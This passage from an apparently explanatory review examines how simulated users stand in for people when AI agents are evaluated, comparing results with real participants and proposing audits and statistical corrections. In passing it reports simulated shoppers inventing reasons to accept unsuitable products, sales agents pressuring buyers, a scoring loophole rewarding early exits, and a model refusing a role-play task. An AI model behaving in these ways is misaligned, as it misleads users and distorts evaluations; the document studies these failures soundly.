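The practised answerer did no better with people. It did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The players also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, detail and fluency. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress when two AI systems work together doesn't seem to predict progress with people.

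Their own table supports a narrower conclusion, because the answerer's practice made almost no difference with bot questioners either. Nearly all of the bots' improvement came from the better questioner, the role that people took over. The study therefore doesn't show that an answerer can improve with a simulated partner but not with people. It does show how easily researchers can credit one partner with a gain that came from the other. The same caution applies to EgoBench, where changing only the user model raised most agents' scores.

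People needed more guesses than the bots in every pairing, so a designer who had tested only with bots would have been too optimistic. The bot questioner ranked pictures by comparing numerical features, while people had to judge by eye, and this may matter more than the questions people asked. Some players also saved effort by typing a single word, such as "people", whereas the bots had learned to ask full questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw no sign that these short questions changed the answerer's performance.

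### Scripted instructions and live human testers

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) examined how well faster tests predict an agent's results with people. The agents moved around a simulated playhouse with furniture and toys. A person, called the setter, gave them instructions such as "take the ball from the shelf" or asked them questions. Evaluating one agent this way took about 2,200 five-minute sessions, or more than 180 hours of human time.

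The least expensive alternative with a simulated setter was a small set of scripted tasks, in which a program gave a fixed instruction and checked the result. Such checks are hard to write because someone has to decide, for example, how high an agent must raise an object to have "lifted" it. Two years earlier, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) had found that human players sometimes thought they had finished a scripted task when the program did not count it as finished. The customers in Zhou and colleagues' study similarly judged results differently from τ-bench's check.

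The team also developed a method that falls between a recording and a live test:

1. Researchers choose a moment from a recorded session between two people, usually around the point when one gives an instruction.
2. The program replays the session up to that moment and makes the agent repeat what the human player did.
3. The agent then takes over and acts freely for a fixed time, while the setter does nothing.
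4. People watch the result on video and mark it as a success or a failure.

Each agent went through 160 such scenarios ten times. Judging them took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing needed.

The team then ranked its agents by each method and compared those rankings with the one from live testing. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.81 for the replayed scenarios, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The reported p-values imply that the scripted comparison covered only about 20 agents, so the true figures could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, with a correlation of 0.64, many pairs of agents could swap places when a person gives the instructions. The scripted tasks were also least informative about the better agents, which developers most need to compare.

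In live testing, people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes those agents look better than they are. EgoBench avoids this bias by giving every agent the same tasks, although a simulated user that reacts to the agent could bring some of it back.

The replay method can't test a conversation, because the setter never answers the agent's questions. The team suggested that a trained agent could play the setter from that point on. Zheng and colleagues' *Interactive Visual Gym* now works roughly this way, and its study with human cooks showed that a simulated partner can talk far more than people do.

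Training against a scripted partner can widen the gap. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), agents trained on automatic scores from scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people, whose requests varied much more. Agents that learned from human feedback did significantly better with people than agents trained only to imitate people. An agent trained on EgoBench's simulated user could likewise do poorly with people, because that user always states its conditions in the same complete form.

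### Searching for a picture by chat

A simulated user can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Chatting Makes Perfect*, Levy, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) built an image search system. The user starts with a short description of the picture they want, ChatGPT generates follow-up questions, and a search program ranks 50,000 pictures after each answer. A search succeeds once the right picture is in the top ten.

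In most of Levy and colleagues' tests, the vision-language model BLIP2 played the user, answering questions about the target picture. With BLIP2 answering, the search succeeded within five questions 78.3% of the time, compared with about 64% from the first description alone. Levy and colleagues then had 93 people answer ChatGPT's questions in 163 dialogues, and the success rate within five questions was 81%. Results with people and with BLIP2 were therefore similar through five questions.

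A cleaner comparison used questions people had written for the older Visual Dialog dataset and changed only who answered them. The right picture ranked higher with human answers than with BLIP2's, though both followed the same trend over the dialogue. Levy and colleagues call the gap small and conclude that BLIP2 is good enough for comparing questioners. They also point out that testing with BLIP2 probably underestimates how well the system would work with people.

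The supplement to *Chatting Makes Perfect* shows why. Given the same questions, people's answers contained about three times as many distinct tokens as BLIP2's (25.29 against 8.24) and often added useful detail. Asked how many tiers a wedding cake had, BLIP2 answered "three", while the person explained that only two were visible because the photo cut off the rest. In another picture, a man has his hand under a baby elephant's leg, but BLIP2 said he wasn't touching the elephant.

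In the text-only studies, by contrast, simulated customers often made the agent's job easier by volunteering more information than people did. The difference is probably due to the models. BLIP2 comes from a period when such models gave short answers, and a more recent one would probably describe the cake at length. So no fixed correction can convert a score with a simulated user into a score with people, and changing the user model may reverse the direction of the error.

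The people in this experiment also had an advantage over real searchers, because they could see the target picture on the screen while they answered. Someone looking for a half-remembered photograph has to rely on memory, so real users would probably answer "I don't remember" more often.

Later work has used models or old recordings in place of live users. *DIR-TIR* (2025) uses a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer questions about the target image and point out how a generated picture differs from it. *Memory-Augmented Query Intent Understanding for Efficient Chat-based Image Retrieval* (2026) tests its system on the recorded Visual Dialog conversations and on dialogues that BLIP2 answered. The people in the recordings were answering another person's questions, so their answers can't show how people would respond to the new system's questions.

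### From simulated patients to a clinic

Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has been tested with simulated users, then actors, then real patients, but only the first two stages involved images. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two stages, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the third.

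| | Simulated patients | Patient actors | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the patient | A program that follows a written scenario | Trained actors with 105 scenarios | 100 adults with their own complaints |
| Pictures | From medical datasets, sent on request | From the scenario, sent on request | None |
| Main evidence of quality | A model that knows the right diagnosis | 18 specialist doctors and the actors | Medical records after eight weeks, and doctors' ratings |

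During development, the simulated patient had instructions to write casually, tell the truth and reveal information gradually. If AMIE asked for a photograph of a rash, the simulated patient could upload one. A second model then scored the conversation.

In the main study, actors took over (25 according to the abstract, 20 according to the methods section). The same actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on seven of the nine measures of how well pictures and documents were handled. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate overall, but the advantage was statistically clear only in the scenarios with clinical documents, not in those with skin photographs or heart tracings.

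AMIE was most accurate on clinical documents with both simulated patients and actors. With simulated patients, its first diagnosis was right 98% of the time for documents, 84% for one set of skin photographs and 28% for heart tracings. A developer could therefore have used the simulation to find the easiest kind of case.

But Saab and colleagues tested several of AMIE's features only in simulation. They found that a structured way of choosing questions raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 75% to 84% on those skin photographs, and that performance hardly changed when they varied the simulated patients' personalities. The actors used only the finished system, so their results can't confirm either finding, and a real anxious patient might behave quite differently from a model instructed to be anxious.

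The actors' results are also little evidence of whether the simulated patient is realistic. The actors and the simulated patient both worked from scenarios that supplied the symptoms, history and pictures. To test the simulated patient, researchers would need to run it and the actors on the same scenarios with the same version of AMIE, then compare what each revealed and how often AMIE was right.

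In the clinic study, a version of AMIE built on a newer model chatted with patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). The study had no comparison group, and the model and the cases differed from those in the actor study, so readers can't tell from these figures how much accuracy changes when real patients replace actors.

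Real patients had problems that simulated scenarios leave out. Some had trouble logging in or sharing their screen, and older patients often took longer because they typed slowly or had long medical histories. The people with the most difficulties were probably the least likely to take part, since the sample was younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients and everyone had to use a device other than a mobile phone.

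### Simulated shoppers who buy the wrong thing

*CUSTOMERSIM* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated customer product pictures and tests the customer itself, whereas AMIE's developers used simulated patients to test a doctor. The benchmark has 468 products in five categories, from laptops to women's clothing, and 360 shopper profiles. Each profile lists preferences and dealbreakers, such as no sports themes, which determine the products the shopper should accept. Some shoppers want something the shop doesn't sell.

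The shopper talks to a sales agent, always played by GPT-5.2, and ends the conversation by adding a product to the cart or leaving. The main score, decision alignment, counts a conversation as correct in two cases:

- The shopper buys a recommended product that fits the profile.
- The shopper leaves without buying, and the agent never recommended a product that fits.

The best models get about a quarter of these decisions wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 72.3%, while the small open model Gemma3-4B scores 41.7%. A common mistake is leniency, in which the shopper accepts a product despite a dealbreaker and invents a reason. An enthusiastic sales agent can also talk the shopper into an unsuitable purchase, and a discouraging agent can talk it out of a good one.

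This kind of leniency would distort a benchmark that relies on the customer's decision, since an agent that recommended the wrong laptop could get credit for a sale. EgoBench is better protected because it compares the cart with a fixed answer. Even there, a lenient user might accept the wrong wine when a careful one would object, so the same agent could score differently with each.

The score also has a loophole, because its published formula counts a shopper as correct if it leaves before hearing any recommendation and so has turned down nothing suitable. Qwen3, another small open model, left in its first turn in 26.78% of conversations. Unless the scoring program treats these conversations separately, they could account for more than half of Qwen3's 48.0% score.

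Pruksachatkun and colleagues improved Gemma3-4B by first training it on shopping conversations rewritten to sound more like real shoppers, then using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions, coherent reasoning and human-sounding language. They trained only on women's clothing and tested on the other four categories, where the final model scored 65.2%.

The reported gain of 23.5 points is measured from a starting figure of 41.7%, which includes women's clothing, a category on which the untrained model did unusually well. On the four test categories alone, the untrained model averaged about 34%, so the gain is closer to 31 points. Nearly all of it came from the first step, which reached 62.3%. The 2.9 points added by reinforcement learning could be due to chance.

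The trained shopper decides better but doesn't talk more like a person. Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared the models with transcripts of real shoppers.

| Shopper | Requirements stated in the first message | Share of complete sentences | Decision alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.99 | 37% | Not measured |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.22 | 93% | 41.7% |
| Gemma3-4B, told to write like a person | 1.81 | 83% | 24.9% |
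| Gemma3-4B after both training steps | 5.69 | 97.5% | 65.2% |

Telling the model to write like a person made its style more natural but its decisions much worse, whereas Qwen3's decisions hardly changed. A designer who adds "be brief and informal" to a simulated user's prompt should check that the simulated user still follows its task.

The empty cell in the table matters most for judging realism, because without human decisions to compare with, it's unclear how far a score of 73% is from human behaviour. Real shoppers also break their own rules when they see something they like or get tired of looking. A simulated shopper that scored 100% would be ideal for testing a sales agent against a fixed answer, but it might be more consistent than any real customer.

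The comparison also doesn't show what the pictures contribute, because the profiles and product data describe features such as colour and fabric in words. A shopper could make many of these decisions without looking at the pictures.

### Photographs that users take themselves

Retailers' product pictures are sharp and well lit, but a person asking for help may send one that is blurred, badly framed or irrelevant. Saab and colleagues' actor study gives some evidence of how poor pictures affect accuracy. When specialists rated a picture's quality as low, both AMIE and the doctors were less likely to have the right diagnosis among their first three, though AMIE's accuracy fell significantly less than the doctors'.

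The pictures in that study were more realistic than most. The skin photographs came from a collection contributed by internet users with skin problems. For half of the heart tracings and documents, the researchers photographed a computer screen with a smartphone, which imitates what a patient might send. They also chose skin photographs and tracings that were hard to diagnose, so some of the low-quality pictures may have been difficult for reasons other than their quality.

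The actors didn't take any pictures themselves. When AMIE asks for another photograph in better light or from a different angle, a real patient could try to take one, but an actor could only send what the scenario contained. The study tests how well AMIE interprets a poor picture, but not how well it helps someone take a better one or whether it detects that they have photographed the wrong arm.

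EgoBench has the same limit, because the agent can't ask the shopper to turn the bottle round. MM-ToolSandBox lets the user send new pictures, but the designers chose them in advance. Real users could make a task harder by sending bad pictures, or easier by fixing them when the agent asks. A fixed set of images can measure the first effect much better than the second.

### Conditional tasks with real users

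None of these studies gave real people a conditional task about objects in view, and neither did Liu and colleagues. The closest evidence covers conditional instructions and visible objects separately. People in the τ-bench studies gave conditional instructions, but without pictures. The human cooks in *Interactive Visual Gym* shared a scene with the assistant, but they did the work themselves and had no conditions to pass on.

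Adding the separate results together wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the two difficulties can interact. A shopper who has heard the prices of two wines might say "OK, the gold one then". The agent has to remember which bottle "the gold one" refers to and recognise that the shopper has already chosen a branch. EgoBench's rules forbid such replies, so its scores don't measure how often an agent would put the right bottle in the cart after hearing one.

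## How can a benchmark check and correct its simulated user?

EgoBench's designers would have to collect their own human data to find out how far its scores are from results with people. But they could find many faults in the simulated user before recruiting anyone. The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost, starting with the lowest. The last check costs little, but it needs the human data from the one before.

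| Check | Extra work | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent without the images | One more set of runs | Tasks that an agent can solve from the wording or from the user's hints | False statements by the user |
| Audit the user's visual claims against the scene | A few hours of reading and watching | Invented or mistaken details | Accurate statements that no real person would make |
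| Vary the user's behaviour as well as its model | Several more sets of runs | Scores that depend on one manner or one model | Faults that every version shares |
| Have people do a sample of easy and hard tasks | Tens of hours of participants' time | A success rate that is too high or too low for people | Which of the user's habits caused the gap |
| Report behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately | Little | A good result on one measure that hides a bad one on another | Anything that nobody measured |

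### Checks without participants

A blind run, in which the agent doesn't get the video, shows how much a score depends on the video. It can't detect a simulated user that misleads the agent, because a misled agent will probably fail with or without the video.

To audit the simulated user, a person reads its messages, marks each claim about how something looks or where it is, and compares it with the video. EgoBench's clips last only 10 to 30 seconds, according to Liu and colleagues. If each conversation takes three minutes to check, 100 would take about five hours. An auditor could have settled the dispute over the black bottle by looking at the shopper's right hand. An auditor who also had the task text could notice omissions, such as the missing "two bottles" in the bitter-wine task.

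The auditor should choose conversations at random from all the runs, including successful ones, because a simulated user that gives away too much can let an agent pass a task it would otherwise fail. If 100 conversations contain no false claim, the true rate of conversations with false claims is very probably below 3%, because at a rate of 3% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

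A model could do the audit more cheaply, but designers would first have to plant errors and see whether it finds them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested existing measures of simulated users this way. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on things like web apps and games, and replayed each one with a normal simulated user and again with a deliberately faulty one. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements, approving broken work and favouring one agent over the others. A set of measures passed if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the faulty user.

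The measures from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a benchmark based on software developers' sessions, each detected six of the ten faults. VISTA's measures, which check whether a simulated user sticks to its profile, detected five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, but its designers built it for customer service, a different kind of work. None of these measures detected when the simulated user favoured one agent.

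Some scores rated faulty simulated users above normal ones. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared groups of normal simulated users with groups told to approve broken work, even the best of VISTA's scores rated the faulty group higher about 99% of the time. Some of the researchers' own scores rose when simulated users ended conversations too early. Their normal simulated user talked for longer than people did, so ending early made the length more realistic, even though the user no longer checked the work properly.

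Their own set of measures detected all ten faults. But they designed it in response to what the other measures had missed, so faults chosen by someone else would be a fairer test. It also detects faults much better in groups of conversations than in single ones. For faults in a user's goal, requirements, role or style, its best score ranked a random normal conversation above a random faulty one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score like this is therefore not reliable enough for discarding individual bad runs.

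EgoBench could test whether its Evaluator catches visual errors by swapping two colours in the simulated user's scene description and counting how many of the resulting messages the Evaluator rejects. The published Evaluator would probably miss most of these errors because it doesn't receive the scene description.

### Varying the user's behaviour

Replacing only the model that plays the user, as EgoBench's designers did, doesn't fix any faults in the prompt. Designers also need to change what the user does, preferably one habit at a time. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* has separate versions of the user, including one that wanders off topic, one that asks for services the agent can't provide, one that loses patience, and one that sends fragments such as "Book train, 2". On 157 of τ-bench's tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 45.5% of the time with a cooperative user. Impatience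 and fragments made almost no difference, but requests for unavailable services lowered its success rate to 41.7% and digressions to 39.5%.

The method used to produce a simulated user's behaviour also affects the results. In this project, the researchers used separate model-based modules to insert digressions and cut messages short, and compared them with simply describing the behaviour in the user's prompt. When users were meant to both digress and send fragments, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of a set of travel and restaurant bookings with the prompted version and 76.1% with the modules. With cooperative users, the figures were nearly equal, at 93.5% and 92.7%. A designer who relied on the prompt alone might have wrongly concluded that the agent handles difficult customers well, because the prompted users were hardly difficult.

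A new user model can also introduce faults. *MIMESIS* (2026), a project on training simulated users, tested agents with several models in the user's role. Claude Opus refused to play the user in a persuasion task, so the program recorded zeros unrelated to the agents' ability. Reading a few conversations with each new user model would reveal such refusals before the zeros were included in an average.

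### Choosing tasks for people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the τ-bench study with 451 participants, recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly and then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Benchmark designers should then report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions still hold. Checking the ranking requires people to do the tasks with more than one agent.

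EgoBench could be run with human participants who watch the clip, read the task and type as the shopper, while the agent and the scoring stay the same. This would take much less time than building the benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks, so 100 conversations would take about 17 hours at most. EgoBench's annotators completed 2.2 tasks per hour. At that rate, having two annotators prepare each of the 1,590 tasks would have taken more than 1,400 hours.

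When the number of conversations is fixed, covering more tasks is usually better than having several people repeat the same ones. The tasks should also come from as many of the 68 videos as possible, because tasks about the same video tend to fail together. Designers who sort tasks by difficulty should use separate simulated runs to do so, so that chance failures in the runs they compare don't affect which tasks count as hard.

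A benchmark should report separate figures for how users behaved, how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that none of six simulated users was best at everything. SimulatorArena's user came closest to reproducing a ranking of agents based on real users' reactions, while another resembled real users more closely. A designer who wants to rank agents would choose SimulatorArena's user, but the other one might have the higher combined score.

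### Correcting a simulated score

A sample of 100 human conversations gives only a rough success rate, and a large set of simulated ones may give a precise but wrong rate. Designers can combine them:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) on the shared tasks

Each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On the shared tasks, the average result with real people minus the average with the simulated user estimates how much the simulated user raises or lowers the score. Adding this difference to the simulated-user score corrects for that error.

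The formula comes from *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. In one application, a vision model labels a large set of galaxy images and people label a small part of it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pairing some real trials with simulated trials of the same set-up. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similarly precise results. They also describe a case in which the simulation differed too much from reality to help.

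*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) also applies the method to simulated people. It has a model predict how a described person would respond in an A/B test, which compares two versions of something, and uses the predictions to reduce the number of participants needed. A benchmark's simulated user has a whole conversation instead of predicting one response, but the formula needs only a pair of results for each shared task.

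Suppose an agent completes 35% of a benchmark's 1,590 tasks with a simulated user. On 100 of those tasks, chosen at random, it succeeds 38% of the time with the simulated user and 30% of the time with people. The corrected rate for the whole benchmark is 35 + (30 − 38) = 27%. This is lower than the 30% observed with people because the 100 tasks happened to be a little easier than the rest. The agent's success rate with the simulated user was three points higher on them than on the whole benchmark, so the formula subtracts three points from the rate with people.

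The precision of the corrected rate depends on how often the person and the simulated user get different results on the same task. If D is the share of shared tasks with different results, d is the average difference and n is the number of shared tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √((D − d²) / n)

In the example, d is −0.08 and n is 100. The table also includes the small chance variation in the simulated rate on all 1,590 tasks.

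| Shared tasks with different results | Success only with the simulated user | Success only with the person | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 27% ± 9 points |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 27% ± 6 points |

The human sample alone would give 30%, also with a margin of about 9 points. So if the results differ on 20 tasks, the 1,590 simulated runs add almost no precision. If the results differ on only 10, the simulated runs add about as much precision as another 100 human conversations would.

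The average gap is eight points in both rows, so a small gap doesn't guarantee a useful simulated user. If the simulated results were unrelated to the human ones, the two would differ on about 45 tasks. The margin would grow to 13 points, and the designers would do better to ignore the simulated runs.

A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this problem by giving the simulated results a weight, w:

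corrected rate = human rate on the shared tasks + w × (simulated rate on all tasks − simulated rate on the shared tasks)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the human sample. The best weight depends on how closely the simulated results track the human ones. With 20 differing results, it is about 0.5, which gives a corrected rate of 28.5% and a margin of about 7.5 points. Running the simulated user several times on each task and averaging the results would also help, because some of the differences are due to chance.

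Both formulas assume that the designers chose the shared tasks at random. If they chose more hard tasks, they should calculate the correction separately for each level of difficulty and weight each result by that level's share of the benchmark. The correction also applies only to the agent and the kind of participants in the sample. When EgoBench's designers changed the user model, most agents' scores rose but one fell, so subtracting the same eight points from every agent's score could leave them in the wrong order.

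### Making the user more lifelike

A more realistic simulated user should need less correction. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) identifies two main approaches to making one: giving the model a richer description of the person and training it on real users' conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried a richer user prompt based on their findings. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 τ-bench tasks.

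| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the user's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |

The persona prompt made the simulated user less polite and slower to give information, as real people are. But it made the simulated user too uncertain and even less likely to change approach. The index fell by 6.3 points, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with real people.

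More than half of the fall in the index comes from the score for reacting to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. This score depends partly on rare habits, so a few messages can change it a lot in a sample of 50 tasks. The rise in calibration error is more worrying for a benchmark because it directly concerns the agent's success rate. However, this was only one prompt for one model, and a different prompt might work better. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found a similar problem when they told simulated shoppers to write like people, which made two of three models worse at following their profiles.

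In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) learned descriptions from conversations instead of writing them by hand. Their system, CUE, turns a real conversation into a list of numbers that represents how the person behaved. A small language model translates the numbers into instructions about style and behaviour. CUE then adds these instructions and examples from similar conversations to the simulated user's normal prompt. It can also generate new lists of numbers to create users who weren't in the data.

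Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE against 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. The agent succeeded in 61% of these. They compared CUE with a plain prompt and with PPol, an earlier method that automatically searches for realistic personas. The table gives the difference between the agent's success rate with the simulated user and its success rate with people.

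| Model playing the user | Plain prompt | PPol | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 45 points | 35 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 22 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 34 points | 12 points |

CUE brought the success rate closer to the human rate with Gemini, moved it further away with Llama, and made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini. PPol's success rate was further from the human rate than the plain prompt's with all three models, although a judge found its users much harder to tell from people. The persona may make the user sound human but also make it less cooperative or less able to follow the task. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend directly measuring how well outcomes with simulated users match those with people. They tested only one agent on these tasks, so it's unclear whether several agents would rank the same with CUE as with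 people.

### Realistic users and a single correct answer

Even a perfectly lifelike user would cause a problem for EgoBench's scoring, because the answer key contains only the cart that follows from the original task. It has no alternative for when the wine shopper forgets to mention the limit of 150 yuan, or hears the prices and decides to buy nothing.

A good reason to keep the simulated user strict is that when every agent receives the same complete instructions, a wrong cart is usually the agent's fault, and a developer can find out what went wrong. Strict tests also detect small differences between agents better, because the user's choices add less random variation.

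But real customers do forget things and change their minds, and an agent trained only with cooperative users may handle this badly. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful conversations with cooperative users. The model then completed 91.6% of bookings for cooperative users, but only 61.2% for users who also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult users to its training raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first. A benchmark with only strict users would have shown almost none of this improvement.

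Designers can include some difficult behaviour while keeping a single correct answer. The same project lets its simulated users ramble and lose their temper, but it uses a program to track which details they have given and repeats any conversation in which they left something out. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has simulated users move from one goal to another in a fixed order, for example from checking bank transactions to disputing one.

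*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by scripting changes to the requirements themselves. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, starts from tasks with a known answer, such as writing code or querying a database. The simulated user either gives a different value and later replaces it with the right one, or adds a condition and later withdraws it. The equivalent in a shopping task would be asking for two bottles and then one, or asking for a sweet wine and then saying that any wine will do. The final request is always the original task, so the original scoring still works. The benchmark includes a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the result.

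All eight models did worse when the simulated user changed its request. They fully solved between 57.6% and 64.0% of 125 tasks when the final request came in a single message, between 28.8% and 44.8% with the fewest changes, and between 18.4% and 26.4% with the most. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison that gave partial credit, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes.

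These conversations are harder than most real ones, because few customers revise a request so often. In a larger trial of the method, they averaged 13 turns with the fewest changes and 37 with the most. The script also sets every change before the conversation starts, so it can test whether an agent discards the old quantity, but not how the agent responds to a shopper who sees the prices and chooses a different bottle.

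A benchmark could keep two separate test sets. The main set would have a strict simulated user, scripted changes and one correct final state for each task. A smaller set would use people, or a simulated user that designers had compared with people, and would let them forget conditions and make new choices. To score the smaller set, a reader could write down what the shopper had asked for by the end of the conversation, before seeing what the agent had put in the cart. A second reader could do the same for some of the conversations to show how often the request was unclear.

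Scoring the smaller set would be slower and less precise, so its results shouldn't be averaged with the main set's. An agent that did well on the main set but poorly on the smaller one might be good at following complete instructions but bad at noticing when a shopper had left something out. The readers could test this by marking each conversation where the shopper left out a condition and recording whether the agent asked about it.
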